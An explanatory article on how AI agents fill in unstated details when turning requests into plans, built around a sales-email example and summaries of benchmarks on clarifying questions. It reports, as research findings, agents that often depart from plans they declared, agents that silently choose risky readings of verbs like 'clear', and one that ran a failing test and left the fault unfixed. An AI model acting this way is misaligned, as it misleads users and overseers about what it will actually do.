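# How AI agents fill in missing details when they turn goals into plans, and how those choices can be shown to users

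## How a goal becomes a plan and what counts as an assumption

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as searching, running code or sending messages, over many steps. Given a goal, it chooses an action, takes it, and checks the result before choosing the next one, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. People use agents to write software, file expenses, search company records and handle email, and they usually describe the job in a sentence or two.

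A request of a sentence or two rarely specifies everything the person wants. A request with such gaps is underspecified, and most everyday requests are underspecified to some degree. The agent has to fill the gaps to act on the request. For example, if the user asks it to email "customers", it has to choose particular people and addresses. Often the user never learns which details the agent filled in, or how.

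Suppose a sales manager at an office furniture company types "email our top customers an offer". She has attached the text of the offer, and everyone at the company knows that such lists have fifty names. Her request still leaves at least five things open, which the agent will come across at different points between reading the request and sending the emails.

### From a goal to steps

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop: the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs human input. In the company's example, an agent files the receipts from a business trip by transcribing each photo, pulling out the amount and vendor, picking an expense category and submitting the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the cap amount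 and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The model works within a harness, a set of standing instructions and guardrails that might include a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write the planning part of the loop as a function:

u(t : t+k) = P(g, r(t), c(t))

Here g is the goal, c(t) is what the agent has retrieved from memory at time t, and r(t) is the result of its reasoning about that material and its latest observation. The output is a sequence of actions from time t to t+k. If an action needs an email address and g doesn't contain one, the address has to come from c(t) or r(t), so the agent has either found it or guessed it. The function produces a plan in both cases, and the two plans can look identical.

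Task decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller steps that the agent can carry out. An agent can plan every step at the start: pull the sales records, rank the customers, take the first fifty, find their addresses, fill in the template, and send. Or it can choose one step at a time, opening the sales database first and deciding what to do next based on what it finds. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, concludes that neither approach is always better. Planning everything at the start keeps the steps coherent but makes the plan more likely to fail when something unexpected happens. Planning step by step makes the agent more robust but takes more computation. The survey also cites one study of data-handling tasks in which a full plan, revised only when necessary, was as accurate as step-by-step planning, while the model processed only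 one-third to one-half as much text.

A plan written in advance lets users check an agent's choices before it acts, but agents often don't follow their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans and then hand them to a generic executor that reacted to one observation at a time. They counted a run as faithful if the declared steps appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the benchmark. The agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. Software can fix much of this problem. When Oota and colleagues replaced the generic executor with ones that enforced the plan's structure, success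 on a benchmark of simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Without such enforcement, a user who approves a plan can't be sure the agent will follow it.

Task decomposition is much older than language models. Hierarchical task network planning, which dates from 1974, starts with a large task and keeps replacing it with smaller ones until only directly executable steps remain. *UMCP*, by Erol, Hendler and Nau, gave the approach a formal theory. It distinguishes primitive tasks, which the system can perform directly, such as moving a block or turning on a switch; compound tasks, such as building a house; and goal tasks, which are conditions to bring about, such as having a house. Buying a house achieves the goal task of having one but does not accomplish the compound task of building one, so it matters which the person meant. The planner picks a task it can't perform directly, chooses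 a stored method for it, replaces the task with the smaller tasks in that method, checks for conflicts among the steps, and repeats the process.

The stored methods are the big difference from today's agents. A human designer wrote them in advance, and the tutorial *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* notes that they can be seen as encoding the user's intent. If a furniture company used such a planner, someone would have written a method for contacting top customers and defined "top" in it. A language-model agent devises its method on the spot, so it can take on jobs that no designer foresaw, but nobody has defined "top" before the agent needs the definition.

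Classical planning also produced the principle of least commitment, which is to leave a choice open until something forces it. Let A1 be writing the email, A2 compiling the list and A3 sending. A least-commitment planner records only that A1 < A3 and A2 < A3, where "<" means "comes before". It doesn't decide whether the email or the list comes first, because nothing depends on that yet. If it later turns out that the email must greet each customer by name, the planner adds A2 < A1. Researchers valued this approach mainly because it reduced the number of possibilities a planner had to search. It also helps when a request is unclear, because an agent that hasn't yet chosen between two readings of "top" can still ask about them without throwing work away. But postponing the choice doesn't settle which reading is right. The sales manager's agent has only a six-word request to work from, whereas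 a classical planner began with a complete goal in a formal language, and any plan that met that goal was correct.

### What counts as an assumption

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which presents a system for extracting assumptions from AI-written code, gives a definition precise enough to use. An implicit assumption is a proposition that meets three conditions:

1. The request doesn't state it.
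2. The output behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request, but would produce a meaningfully different output.

Wu calls two programs "meaningfully different" if their observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the request doesn't exclude. Suppose a developer asks for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token, and the model writes one that hashes passwords with MD5, an old method. A program using bcrypt, a stronger method, would also have satisfied the request. The choice of MD5 is an implicit assumption because the two methods give different results for any password, and it is dangerous because MD5 is weak.

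The definition also applies to agents if we replace the code with the agent's actions. An assumption is then a detail that the request left open and the agent chose and acted on, when another acceptable choice would have changed the result. It is a silent assumption if nobody tells the user about it.

If the manager had written "top customers by revenue" and the agent had ranked them by number of orders, the agent would have broken an instruction, which the first condition excludes. The second condition excludes ideas that the agent considered but never acted on. The third excludes the many choices that nobody cares about, such as whether the agent sorts the list in a spreadsheet or with a script.

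Factual errors are harder to distinguish from assumptions. Suppose the agent misreads a decimal point and credits a customer with $90,000 of purchases instead of $9,000. The request didn't state the figure, the agent acted on it, and the right figure would have changed the list, so read literally, the error meets all three conditions. The word "acceptable" rules it out, because no manager who typed that request would have accepted the wrong figure, and the correct figure in the ledger is the same whoever asks. Ranking by revenue is an assumption because it would satisfy one manager and annoy another who typed the same sentence. More careful checking will catch the misread decimal point, but checking the ledger won't show the agent which sense of "top" the manager had in mind.

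There is one more wrinkle. Wu's test covers every input that the request allows, which suits a program that will run thousands of times. An email campaign runs once. If the company's fifty biggest spenders happen also to be its fifty most frequent buyers, the choice between revenue and orders changed nothing on this occasion, and the manager lost nothing by not hearing about it. (She might next quarter, if the agent reuses its method.)

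### Where assumptions enter

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) divides an agent's job into understanding a goal, planning how to achieve it, and carrying out the plan. The agent can make assumptions at any of these stages, and the manager's request involves some at each.

The first enters when the agent reads the goal. "Top" could mean the customers who spend the most or the ones who order most often. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same request, "List top customers", as an example of a case where the agent knows what to produce but lacks the parameters. In an invented example with three customers, Hartley placed a single order this year, for $90,000, Okoro placed 45 orders worth $30,000 in total, and Lindqvist has bought nothing this year but spent $200,000 last year. Hartley ranks first by this year's revenue, and Okoro ranks first by this year's number of orders.

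The agent has to make two more choices when it splits the goal into steps. The step "pull the sales records" needs a start date. Lindqvist tops the revenue ranking if the records start in January of last year, but isn't on the list if they start in January of this year. For the step "add up each customer's spending", the agent has to decide whether to subtract refunds. Hartley returned $70,000 worth of desks, and after refunds has spent less than Okoro. The manager's sentence contains nothing about refunds. The question arose because the agent chose to rank by revenue. If it had ranked by orders, it would instead have had to decide whether a returned order still counts.

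The last two come up only during execution. The agent opens Okoro's record and finds two addresses, one for the person who places the orders and one for the accounts department. It could not have known this while planning. Once the emails are ready, "email" might mean sending them or leaving fifty drafts for the manager to review. Agents handle verbs like this badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which a word in the instructions had readings with very different consequences, such as "finalize" (save or send) and "clear" (archive or delete). No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them. Some models happened to take the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". *AM-Bench* (2026) similarly distinguishes a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change in technical work, and advises users to state which one they want.

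The stage at which an assumption enters limits what the manager can be shown and when. A plan displayed in advance could include the ranking rule, the period and the treatment of refunds, but not Okoro's two addresses, because the agent hadn't opened the record yet.

### Five guesses at once

Suppose the agent simply guesses all five details, that each guess has an 80% chance of matching what the manager wants, and that the guesses are independent of one another. The chance that all five match is

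0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If an agent planning an email campaign has to guess five details and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right about one time in three, assuming the guesses are independent. At 95% per guess, the figure is still only 77%. Five is a reasonable count, since Wu found an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions in each piece of generated code, mostly for tasks far more self-contained than an email campaign.

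In practice, however, an agent's guesses aren't independent, because they depend on the same idea of what the user wants. If the manager wants to thank loyal buyers, she probably wants a ranking by number of orders over a long period, with the email going to the person who places them. If she wants to protect the company's largest accounts, ranking by revenue after refunds makes more sense. An agent will therefore tend to get several details right or wrong together, depending on whether it has understood her purpose.

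How much difference this makes depends on how strongly the guesses are linked. If all five are always right or wrong together, the job is fully correct 80% of the time. If no two are ever wrong on the same job, the mistakes from each fall on a separate 20% of jobs, so every job has one mistake and none is fully correct. Knowing only that each guess is right 80% of the time therefore puts the chance of a fully correct job anywhere from 0% to 80%. A shared picture of the user makes mistakes cluster, so 33% is probably too pessimistic for the sales manager, but the jobs that do go wrong will have three or four mistakes instead of one.

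Results from Pu and colleagues allow a rough check of whether missing details affect success independently. They deleted details from tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and gave each model three attempts. GPT-5.2, which had solved all of the complete tasks, solved 44.7% of those with one detail missing and 40.3% of those with two. If the effects were independent, the second figure would be about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 60.5% to 38.7%, close to the 37% expected under independence. The tasks with one missing detail weren't matched to those with two, so these results at best suggest that multiplying probabilities is unreliable here.

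### What an agent can do about an open detail

The agent can look the answer up, ask the user, go ahead and tell the user what it assumed, or go ahead and say nothing.

Looking things up is the oldest of these. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described a software agent they had built for the internet of the early 1990s and discussed the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The request doesn't specify which Mitchell, which memos, whether to use email or fax, or what to do if the memos are confidential. The agent first searched the university's directory for everyone named Mitchell and asked the user only if it found more than one. They argued that asking every time would have been a nuisance, because a surname like Satyanarayanan may well identify a single person. The agent also estimated how much work a search would take before starting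 it. If the user had left out the university, the agent would have had to search the entire internet for Mitchells, so it would have asked for a workplace or a city instead.

A lookup can give a better answer than the user would, without any effort from the user. Last spring's campaign folder may record exactly how the company defines a top customer, including how it treats refunds, while the manager would have to stop and think. Some missing details aren't recorded anywhere. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. A lookup can also mislead. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which agents acted on a claim they found in their environment, such as in a file or a log, without checking it against current evidence.

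For matters of intent, the case for asking a clarifying question (one the agent puts to the user to settle an open detail before acting on it) is hard to beat. The manager knows why she wants the emails sent. One line from her would settle "top" for good, and no apology afterwards fully takes back fifty misdirected discounts. Against this stands the cost of the question. Pu and colleagues list three parts to it: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that a user loses in an agent that keeps asking. They conclude that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. In its simplest form, the agent asks when

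p × L > c

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking. Say a wrong guess about "top" would cost the manager two hours of repair work, and a question costs her five minutes, most of it spent getting back to what she was doing. With p at 20%, the expected loss is 24 minutes and the agent should ask. If the open detail is whether to begin with "Dear" or "Hello", the loss is perhaps a minute, the expected loss is twelve seconds, and the agent should leave her alone.

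Agents don't know p or L very well, and when they are allowed to ask questions, they can ask many pointless ones. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn an engineer's written brief into the design of a mechanical part. Letting the main model ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs already contained every detail. Restricting questions to items that the agent itself had marked as assumed stopped the needless questions, but three correct outcomes were also lost because the agent didn't ask about the items it had marked.

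*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a simulated user, a language model that has the missing details and answers the agent's questions. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a strategy built around clarification cut the average number of incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28. But conversations became more than twice as long, the average number of repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

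A simulated user is also always available. If the manager is out until four o'clock, a question at ten delays the agent by six hours. The value of c also changes. Anthropic observes that when a task needs approval for dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. By the tenth question the manager may be clicking "yes" without reading, in which case the questions take up her time without protecting her.

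Disclosure avoids the wait because the agent makes the assumption, carries on, and tells the user about it, ideally while the action can still be undone. A note such as "Ranked by revenue since January, after refunds" takes two seconds to read. It is also easier to respond to than a question in advance, because the manager can look at the actual list and notice that Lindqvist is missing. Wu makes this argument for code, since disclosed assumptions are about what the model decided, while clarifying questions are about what might matter. Good disclosure means surfacing an assumption, which means putting it before the user in a form they can check and change, rather than deep in a long summary.

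If the emails have already gone out, a note about the ranking rule can explain the choice but comes too late to change it. Models also differ greatly in whether they disclose their assumptions. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks in *AgentHabit* and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them out. In their example, a traveller who relies on public transport books accommodation based on an AI-written itinerary, then discovers that the itinerary assumes a car.

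The remaining option is to proceed without telling the user, which is the right policy for details where the agent is nearly certain or where a mistake would be trivial. People delegate to stop thinking about details. An agent that reported every choice would bury the important ones among many that didn't matter, and reading takes effort, just as answering does. Agents also fill some gaps correctly time after time. Pu and colleagues call these gaps benign, and users gain nothing from being told about them.

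Leaving out an assumption is defensible only if the agent noticed the missing detail and judged it minor. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into three groups: the agent asked, the agent stated an assumption and proceeded, or the agent showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing. When an agent says nothing, the user can't tell whether it considered the detail or overlooked it.

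An agent can also mix the options within a single job. The sales manager's agent could take the period and the refund rule from last spring's campaign, ask her only whether to use revenue or orders, and tell her in one line that it wrote to the buyers rather than the accounts departments. It could then leave the emails as drafts. That is also an assumption, since she may have wanted them sent, but it is easy to reverse, and she can still change any of the other four choices before she sends the emails.

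## Removing details from long tasks: the LHAW experiments

To measure how much a missing detail hurts an agent's performance, researchers need a complete version of the same request for comparison, and the sales manager never wrote one. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, therefore started with long tasks that had complete instructions and an automatic check of the result. They removed one or two details and measured how much worse agents did. In February 2026, they released the method, LHAW (for "Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows"), along with 285 incomplete tasks.

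The tasks come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro requires agents to fix faults in real software projects.

### How LHAW removes a detail

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the complete instructions and picks out short pieces of information that an agent would need. It gives each piece two scores, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is the damage done if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they rank the pieces:

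priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In a payroll task, for example, the agent has to read an attendance file and save its results under a given name. Results saved under the wrong name fail the automatic check, so the name's criticality is 1. The agent has no way to discover the name, so the name's guessability is 0 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the attendance file also has a criticality of 1, but the agent could list the folder's contents and probably spot it, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5.

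The model then rewrites the instructions without the chosen piece. For example, one task asks for a spreadsheet with sky blue (#87CEEB) header cells. The model can delete the colour, leaving only the instruction to change the background, or replace it with vague wording ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic phrase ("an appropriate color"). All 285 published tasks use deletion.

The scores are only a language model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each rewritten task several times. They call a task outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results differed, and benign if every attempt succeeded with the same result. They threw out tasks where the deletion had created a different but complete request. For example, without the age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users, and an agent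 that returns all users has answered it correctly. Of 233 rewritten tasks from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and the other 18 were new requests.

These trial runs are the best part of the method, because a request can look very vague and still cause no problems. But the labels depend on the agent as well as the request. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

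### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues studied failures on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany and sorted the missing information into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", with no subject or reader |
| Constraint | A rule, threshold or method | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
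| Input | Which file, database or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", when there are several |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

The manager's "top customers" lacks a constraint, and her "email" lacks part of the goal, because it could mean sending the messages or leaving them as drafts. The category of a gap is a poor guide to how hard it is to fill. In one payroll task, the researchers removed a goal by deleting the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The agent still had to create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", and most clerks would infer the missing instruction from those.

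On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 37% and 42% of the tasks that lacked a goal, constraint or input, but 92% of those that lacked context. Only about a dozen tasks lacked context, though the other four models also did well on them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a missing goal reduced success the most. Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% of the tasks that lacked a goal and 91% of those that lacked an input, plausibly because an agent can often find a missing file by searching the project but can't learn what the user intended that way.

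### What agents lost and what asking recovered

Each agent attempted the incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking questions. The questions went to a simulated user, usually GPT-4.1, which had the complete instructions and a list of the missing details. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask |
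|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |

(GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily do better on SWE-Bench Pro with details missing. The 88% comes from 75 complete tasks and the 91% from 100 incomplete versions of them.)

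The fall from 100% to 47% is dramatic, but its size depends on choices the researchers made. They built the MCP-Atlas set from 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of these respectively:

0.5 × 14% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 47%

With only benign tasks, the score would have been 90%, so the 47% doesn't measure how often agents will fail on everyday requests. The 100% is also partly due to selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved at least once. Rerunning the complete tasks would probably have produced some of the drop.

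Being able to ask questions helped Opus 4.5 much more on the outcome-critical tasks, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%, than on the divergent ones, where it rose from 73% to 77%. It still failed 30% of the outcome-critical tasks, even though the user it could ask knew the missing details.

Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing overall on SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because it seldom asked the simulated user, who had useful answers to give. It asked a question in 11% of its runs, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2. On the outcome-critical tasks, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 45% to 48% and GPT-5.2 from 0% to 71%.

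Bad questions account for some of the remaining failures. Pu and colleagues had a language model grade the agents' questions on MCP-Atlas, and the most common fault was bundling several questions into one. Questions were aimed at the wrong thing in 41% of all runs with questions and 58% of those that failed. Agents asked too few questions in 26% of all runs with questions and 48% of those that failed.

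### The price of a question

Pu and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent asks by dividing its gain in success, in percentage points, by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, each model made 300 attempts. Opus 4.5 asked questions in 188 of them, at 1.10 questions each, and GPT-5.2 in 280, at 1.73 each:

Opus 4.5: 188 × 1.10 ≈ 207 questions, and 31 ÷ 207 ≈ 0.15 points per question

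GPT-5.2: 280 × 1.73 ≈ 484 questions, and 32 ÷ 484 ≈ 0.07 points per question

There were 100 tasks, so one percentage point equals one task. Opus 4.5 asked about seven questions for each extra task it solved, and GPT-5.2 asked about fifteen, counting all three attempts at each task.

Whether GPT-5.2 asks too many questions depends on how much time a failed task wastes. If a question takes the user five minutes and a failed task wastes two hours, as in the sales manager's case, fifteen questions take 75 minutes and save 120, so even GPT-5.2's questions save time overall. An agent can also get a high ratio by rarely asking. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest ratio, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked questions in only 18% of its runs and gained less than five points. A user who cares about finished work would prefer a larger gain, even with a lower ratio.

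Agents adjust how many questions they ask when told how available the user is. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 one of three descriptions of the user. The supervisor was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, the standard user was busy with other work but available, and the executive was to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked the supervisor 266 questions, the standard user 241 and the executive 124. With no description, it asked 186.

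Each added question helped less as the agent asked more. When the user was described as an executive, the agent's questions raised its partial progress, the share of a task's checkpoints it passed, by 16.7 points. With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions and the gain rose to 23.3 points, an increase of about 0.11 points per added question. With a supervisor, it asked a further 80 questions and the gain rose to 25.6 points, an increase of about 0.03 per added question. Sonnet 4.5 was also fairly good at choosing when to ask. It asked about one question per run when the task was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting, and about one every five runs when the task was benign and the user was the executive.

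### Vague wording and plans

Pu and colleagues tried the three ways of rewriting on the TheAgentCompany tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It solved 29.6% of the tasks when a detail was deleted, 27.5% when a generic phrase replaced it, and 19.2% when vague wording replaced it. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong choice, whereas it may notice that a deleted detail is missing. The comparison measured successes but not questions, so it doesn't establish the reason. Another of their results fits this explanation, though. When Opus 4.5 could ask questions, it solved 74% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with one detail missing and 81% of those with two, possibly because larger gaps are easier to notice.

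This matters because people often describe a detail vaguely, as in "the file" or "our top customers", instead of leaving it out entirely. The published tasks all use deletion, so they may be easier than the requests that agents receive at work.

Pu and colleagues tested four styles of instruction with GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany, and the agent asked the most questions when told to plan before acting. It asked in 80% of runs, compared with 73% under the standard instructions, and averaged 2.5 questions in those runs instead of 1.8. But when questions were allowed, it solved 37% of tasks with planning and 40% with the standard instructions. Planning raised the share of runs with questions from 58% to 88% on the benign tasks, where the agent needed no help, but only from 74% to 77% on the outcome-critical ones. Planning seems to have turned up unspecified details without helping the agent tell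 which ones mattered, though this was one model on one benchmark, with just 15 benign tasks.

### When the answer arrives

An answer can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reused 84 of the LHAW tasks and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They expected the value of an answer, V, to shrink as the agent commits itself:

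V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on the missing detail. If the manager's agent has taken ten actions and eight of them depend on what "top" means, C(t) is 0.8, and her answer keeps at most a fifth of its original value.

On MCP-Atlas, the results for missing goals fit this well. Agents solved 40% of these tasks when they got no answer and 78% when the answer came a tenth of the way through, which on such short tasks is after the first action or two. When it came 30% of the way through, they solved 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped. Answers about missing inputs lost their value more gradually and still helped slightly at the halfway point.

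On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, supplying a missing goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The formula treats past actions as permanent, but an agent can rewrite code. The deadlines are therefore less general than the MCP-Atlas figures suggest, and some rest on only about twenty combinations of model and task. They are still a problem for agents that must decide for themselves when to ask. In 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When agents did ask, the first question came around the middle of the work on average.

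### When models guess

An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, and the benign tasks show that guesses are often good. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how good these guesses are and how long they stay good, using the standing instructions that developers write for AI products such as a travel adviser. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each set of instructions stated ten of the 20 requirements for a job, and the researchers checked whether the model's output also met the other ten.

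In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers are also most likely to forget these situational requirements, because they don't come up in the first few tests.

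A model that correctly guesses unstated requirements can stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. For 5.9% of the unstated requirements, the rate at which the models met them fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share among stated requirements. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who relied on skimmable text would have received different output without changing anything. An agent's unstated assumptions can change in the same way, and a user who doesn't know about an assumption has no reason to check it after an update.

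Stating every requirement also causes problems, because models miss more of them when the list is long. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. With 19 stated together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but models also missed some that had no conflict. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the best subset to state. It raised the average score by 3.8% and shortened the instructions by more than 40%, largely by leaving out what the model would do anyway. The models in this study are old, and current ones probably handle longer lists better. The advice to focus on requirements that a model won't guess should hold up better than the percentages.

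### Ambig-SWE, the earlier coding experiment

A year before LHAW, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on incomplete requests. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of software faults, removing much of the detail. Agents worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full version. LHAW's deletions are more precise, so researchers can trace a failure to a particular missing detail.

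When the researchers required agents to ask questions, the answers improved success on the short reports by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models asked good questions because they read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

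By default, the agents almost never asked for missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a separate test in which each agent received either a full report or a short one and could choose whether to ask questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the short reports. With a firmer instruction to check for missing information, it failed to ask about 9%, but it also asked about 24% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when encouraged.

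In LHAW, the agents' instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. Ordinary users give no such warning, so we can't assume that agents in everyday use would ask as often as they did in LHAW.

### Artificial gaps and real ones

Both experiments used requests with details deliberately removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with naturally vague ones and found that the natural ones contained more code snippets, error messages and links. They couldn't test agents on the natural reports because, without a written complete version, they couldn't tell whether an answer had fixed the problem. Any experiment of this type has the same difficulty. LHAW also leaves out requests with several valid readings, such as a data task that doesn't specify what to predict.

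*SWE-Together* (2026) gets closer to real use by rebuilding 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, with a simulated user that keeps the original person's intentions. Stronger agents generally finished more tasks and needed fewer corrections. But the tasks come from sessions selected for their clear goals, which leaves out the people who were most confused about what they wanted.

The simulated user is a more serious weakness. LHAW's user answers immediately, knows exactly what is missing and supplies the precise value. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person. The one in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) behaves more like a real person, starting with an incomplete request and gradually revealing the rest while reviewing the agent's work. But unlike many people, it still knows what it wants from the start.

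Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. They then built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know the missing requirements, but an agent can discover them. In one, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks the agent to add a retry. The payment records show that most timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so the agent can't learn it by asking her.

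Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these partial instructions than on full ones. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64% to 11%. Planning first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models Liu and colleagues tried it on, and it lowered two. In 72 of the 100 failed runs they examined, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements, for example by running a test that showed the fault and never fixing it. LHAW can't detect this sort of failure, because its simulated user always has the answer.

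### Newer models

The models in the LHAW study are about a year old, and the best evidence on newer models comes from a related test, also by Scale AI. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), people inserted three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks, so that an agent had to ask about every gap to finish the task. Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work, like the customer record with two email addresses. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the instructions. A plan written before the work started would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

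Trinh and colleagues score questions differently from Pu and colleagues. They combine precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%. An agent that doesn't ask about most of the gaps also scores badly, so this score corrects the main fault of gain per question.

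In April 2026, four leading models solved between 67% and 91% of these tasks with full information, but between 1% and 39% when they had to decide whether to ask. Newer models are much better at this. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with a score of 80%, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, Opus 4.6 at 38% and GPT-5.3 Codex at 4%.

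Even so, missing information is still a bigger obstacle than difficult coding. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the current version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the instructions are complete, but scores 57% on HiL-Bench. The two tests run the model in different software, and half of HiL-Bench is database queries, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

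## Choosing what to predict: the Ambig-DS experiments

If the sales manager asks an agent to predict which customers the company is about to lose, the agent first has to decide what "lose" means. Her customer table might have one column for closed accounts and another for customers who haven't ordered in a year. The agent can train a good model on either, and all its later work depends on which one it picks. LHAW doesn't include requests like this.

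Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk released Ambig-DS in May 2026 to test how agents handle missing details. The tasks come from data-science competitions, where contestants get a table of past cases with the answers and must predict the answers for new cases. The column of answers is the target, and the formula that scores the predictions is the metric. The competitions specify both, but Ambig-DS hides the target in 51 tasks and the metric in another 61.

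### Hiding the target

One of the original tasks is to forecast hourly bike rentals, and the target column is named "count". Stoisser and colleagues renamed this column "val_1" and added a false target, "val_2". They also gave the weather and season columns names like "f_01" and changed "predict count" to "predict value". The true target is "val_1" in 31 of the 51 tasks and "val_2" in the other 20.

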